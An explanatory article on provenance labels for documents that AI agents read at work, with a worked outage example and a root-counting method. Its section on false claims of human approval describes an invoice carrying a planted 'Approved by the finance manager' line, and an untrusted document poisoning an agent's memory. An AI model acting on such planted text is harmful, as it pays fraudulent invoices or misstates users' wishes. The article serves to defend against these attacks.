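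The effect on individual documents can be larger than these averages. For one document, Claude's average rating varied by 0.85 points depending on the name. In a small additional test with another document, adding "Claude" to the name raised the rating by about 0.7 points when the text was part of the prompt and lowered the rating by about 0.3 when Claude read the text as an uploaded file. A company therefore can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed number of points.

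The type of task explains much of the disagreement between these studies. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models judge the same blog posts by voting for the best one and by rating the quality of each. Changing the name of the supposed author shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but quality ratings by at most 12. A small change in rating can reverse a vote. If two drafts deserve 7.0 and 6.9 points, and a label lowers the better one to 6.8, it now loses every direct comparison. Labels can also affect judgments of literary style, which have no correct answer, more than judgments of statements that a model already agrees with almost completely.

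An agent that has to pick one document from several is more exposed to label bias than one that rates each document separately. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied such choices with twelve models. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose one of three articles. When the researchers swapped the names of the news outlets, the choices shifted noticeably, because many models favored certain outlets regardless of the article. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little and sometimes made the preference stronger.

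A concrete instruction worked better. When choosing a seller on Amazon, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. So for the incident page, "compare the stated cause with the server logs" is probably a better instruction than "be careful with AI-generated text".

### A label is not a check

One of Queneau's exercises shows how a label can change a model's judgment without making it examine the text. The exercise forbids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contained it nine times. A model that checked would have found the errors under any label. The models chose this version in 29% of trials when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and in 64% when the label named a human author. One model praised the text for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People were less likely to choose it under the human label, though only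 about 30 judged each version.

The models were stricter with the AI label, but not because they had counted the letters. Similarly, an agent that hasn't opened the server logs may give the cause stated on an incident page less weight because the page is marked "AI generated", even if the cause is correct, and may accept a false cause from a page labeled as human-written.

Labels do not always have this effect. The models in *Label Over Logic?* rated arguments much the same under every label. Since nobody can predict the effect for a new model and task, a company should use the origin mainly to control what its software does, and rely less on how the model reacts to it.

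### A procedure for using the marks

The following five steps put most of the work into the software around the model:

1. **Pass the origin in a separate field.** The platform fills in the field from its own records. If a document contains the sentence "A human wrote this", the software treats it as part of the text and doesn't copy it into the field.
2. **Verify the field before the model sees the document.** The software checks any signature and makes sure that the record belongs to this version of the text. If the check fails or there is no record, it sets the origin to "unknown".
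3. **Attach rules to the field.** For example, the payment tool could refuse to send money unless a person has checked the source of the bank details. The tool enforces the rule itself, so a persuasive document can't talk the agent out of it.
4. **Carry the origins forward.** When the agent writes something, the software records every document that the agent read for the task and copies their origins into the new record.
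5. **Count documents with a common origin once.** The software does this before it tells the model how many sources support a claim.

The model doesn't need to see every field. If its task is to choose the better of two drafts, the software should hide who wrote them, as Saraf and colleagues recommend for evaluations. If its task is to find the cause of an outage, the model should see what each document is based on and whether anyone checked the facts.

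Step 4 deliberately includes documents that the agent read but may not have used. This makes the list too long, but the alternative is to rely on the model's own account of what influenced it. The software can keep a second, shorter list of the sources that the agent cites.

### Three documents about one outage

Suppose the second agent finds the wiki page, the ticket and a report by Lea, a database administrator. The software gives it these records:

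| Document | Written by | Original evidence | Facts checked by | What it gives as the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page | incident-agent | Server log | Nobody | No free database connections |
| Ticket | incident-agent | Server log | Nobody | No free database connections |
| Database report | Lea | Database measurements | Lea | At most 60% of connections in use |

A simple count gives two documents against one, in favor of raising the limit. He and Yu's definition of independence gives a different result. They trace each document back to its roots, the original items that do not derive from anything else on record. Two documents are independent only if both have at least one recognized root and they have no root in common:

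```text
roots(A) ≠ ∅,  roots(B) ≠ ∅,  roots(A) ∩ roots(B) = ∅
```

The wiki page and the ticket both have the server log as their only root, so they count as one source. Lea's report is independent because its root is the database measurements. That leaves one source against one, so the agent has to look at the evidence. Lea measured the connections, while the first agent only inferred that they had run out. If the company has a rule that changes to a running service need a checked cause, the software blocks the change and the agent asks Mara or Lea to look into it.

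The agent's own report then gets this record, with invented field names:

```json
{
  "document": "wiki-outage-52",
  "written_by": "investigation-agent",
  "inputs": ["wiki-outage-47", "OPS-47", "db-report-112"],
  "roots": ["checkout-server-log-2026-11-12",
            "db-measurements-2026-11-12"],
  "added_by_agent": ["The new slowdown may have another cause"],
  "facts_checked_by": ""
}
```

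The field `added_by_agent` records which connections an agent added itself, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests. A later agent can then see that this sentence is not in any of the three documents.

The new report shares a root with each of the other three documents, so it does not count as further support. If a program groups any documents that share a root, the new report links the server log to the database measurements, and the program wrongly counts all four documents as one source. The correct count is two, the largest number of documents that can be chosen without any two sharing a root.

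Counting once can also be too strict, for example when two engineers read the same log separately and reach the same conclusion. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) discusses a finer method, proposed by Wu, that gives a group of n related documents the combined weight of this many independent ones:

```text
n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))
```

Here ρ is how closely the documents depend on each other, from 0 to 1. At 1, any number of documents counts as one. At 0.5, three documents count as 1.5, and even a thousand count as slightly less than two. A company will rarely know ρ, so counting the documents as one is the safer default.

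Under He and Yu's definition, a document without a known root cannot confirm anything. This will rule out many old wiki pages as confirmation, but the agent can still use them as clues about where to look. Even records with different roots may not be independent, because one faulty model can misread two separate logs in the same way. The record should therefore also name the model, as the ticket record described earlier does.

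### False claims of human approval

In a system where agents need a person's permission to act, an attacker gains the most by faking an approval. Suppose an agent may pay only invoices that the finance manager has approved, and an invoice arrives containing the line "Approved by the finance manager". The agent reads this line as text, like everything else it receives, and the words don't show who wrote them. The agent may conclude that it has permission and pay the invoice.

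An untrusted claim becomes harder to recognize once an agent has stored it. In a case He and Yu describe, an agent reads an untrusted document that falsely says the user prefers to make data public. The agent's memory system condenses this into a note about the user that omits the source. In a later session, the agent finds the note and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

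False approvals can also arise without an attacker, for example when an agent summarizing a conversation shortens "Mara approved the layout" to "approved by Mara".

Experiments on other claims about sources suggest that such lines could work. All 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' study favored information with a named source over information without one. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could imitate the names and web addresses of sources that models favor. But when Metales and colleagues falsely described copies as independent reports, none of their four models accepted significantly more false claims. This result is only slightly reassuring, because the models already accepted most of the copies without the false description.

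The best protection is to store approvals where neither the agent nor the author of a document can write them. Each approval should name the person, the version and the permitted action, including the amount if it is a payment. The payment tool then looks up the approval directly instead of relying on what the model concluded from the invoice. If an approval cited in a document isn't on record, the software should alert a person.

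A source tag alone is not enough for an agent to decide whether it can state a claim without qualification. Of the 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote, 19 contained a statement that an agent should not make without qualification. A program that used simple source tags let 18 of the 19 through. Their own program, which also checked what the evidence supported, whether it was still valid and who was allowed to see it, stopped all 19 and let the five legitimate statements through. The cases were already in structured form, so the result shows that the rules work as designed, but not how well a model would extract the right claims from ordinary text.

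### When almost everything counts as AI-derived

The main objection to passing on origins is that nearly every document will soon carry the AI mark. Suppose AI helped to write 20% of a company's documents, and each new document draws on five randomly chosen earlier ones. The chance that at least one of the five is AI-derived is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the next documents each draw on five of these, more than 99% will be AI-derived, even if people write all of them. Using outside sources doesn't avoid the problem. Druck and Smith ran an AI detector on the web pages that ChatGPT cited in answering their questions. It classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

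The objection is right about a simple yes/no mark, because a rule such as "ignore AI-derived documents" would soon leave an agent with almost nothing to read. But the procedure above doesn't depend on that mark. In the outage example, the agent counts the wiki page and the ticket as one source because both draw on the same server log, and it would do the same if a person had written them.

A person's check can also add information at any point in the chain. If Mara compares the stated cause with the database measurements, her check becomes a new record with its own evidence. The page is still AI-derived, but the claim no longer depends only on the first agent's inference. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the whole web, with four machine-readable levels of human supervision and a signed chain linking each text to its sources.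 The design has not been tested, and websites would have little reason to admit to a low level of supervision.

The objection remains strong for material from outside the company, because most web pages have no reliable record of their origin and an agent can't tell which of them share a source. Inside the company, the main difficulty is the amount of human checking. If every small edit needs a checked source, people will start approving edits without reading them, and the records will contain false approvals even without an attack. A company should therefore start by requiring checks for payments, access to customer data and changes to running services, where a mistake can do enough harm to justify someone's time.
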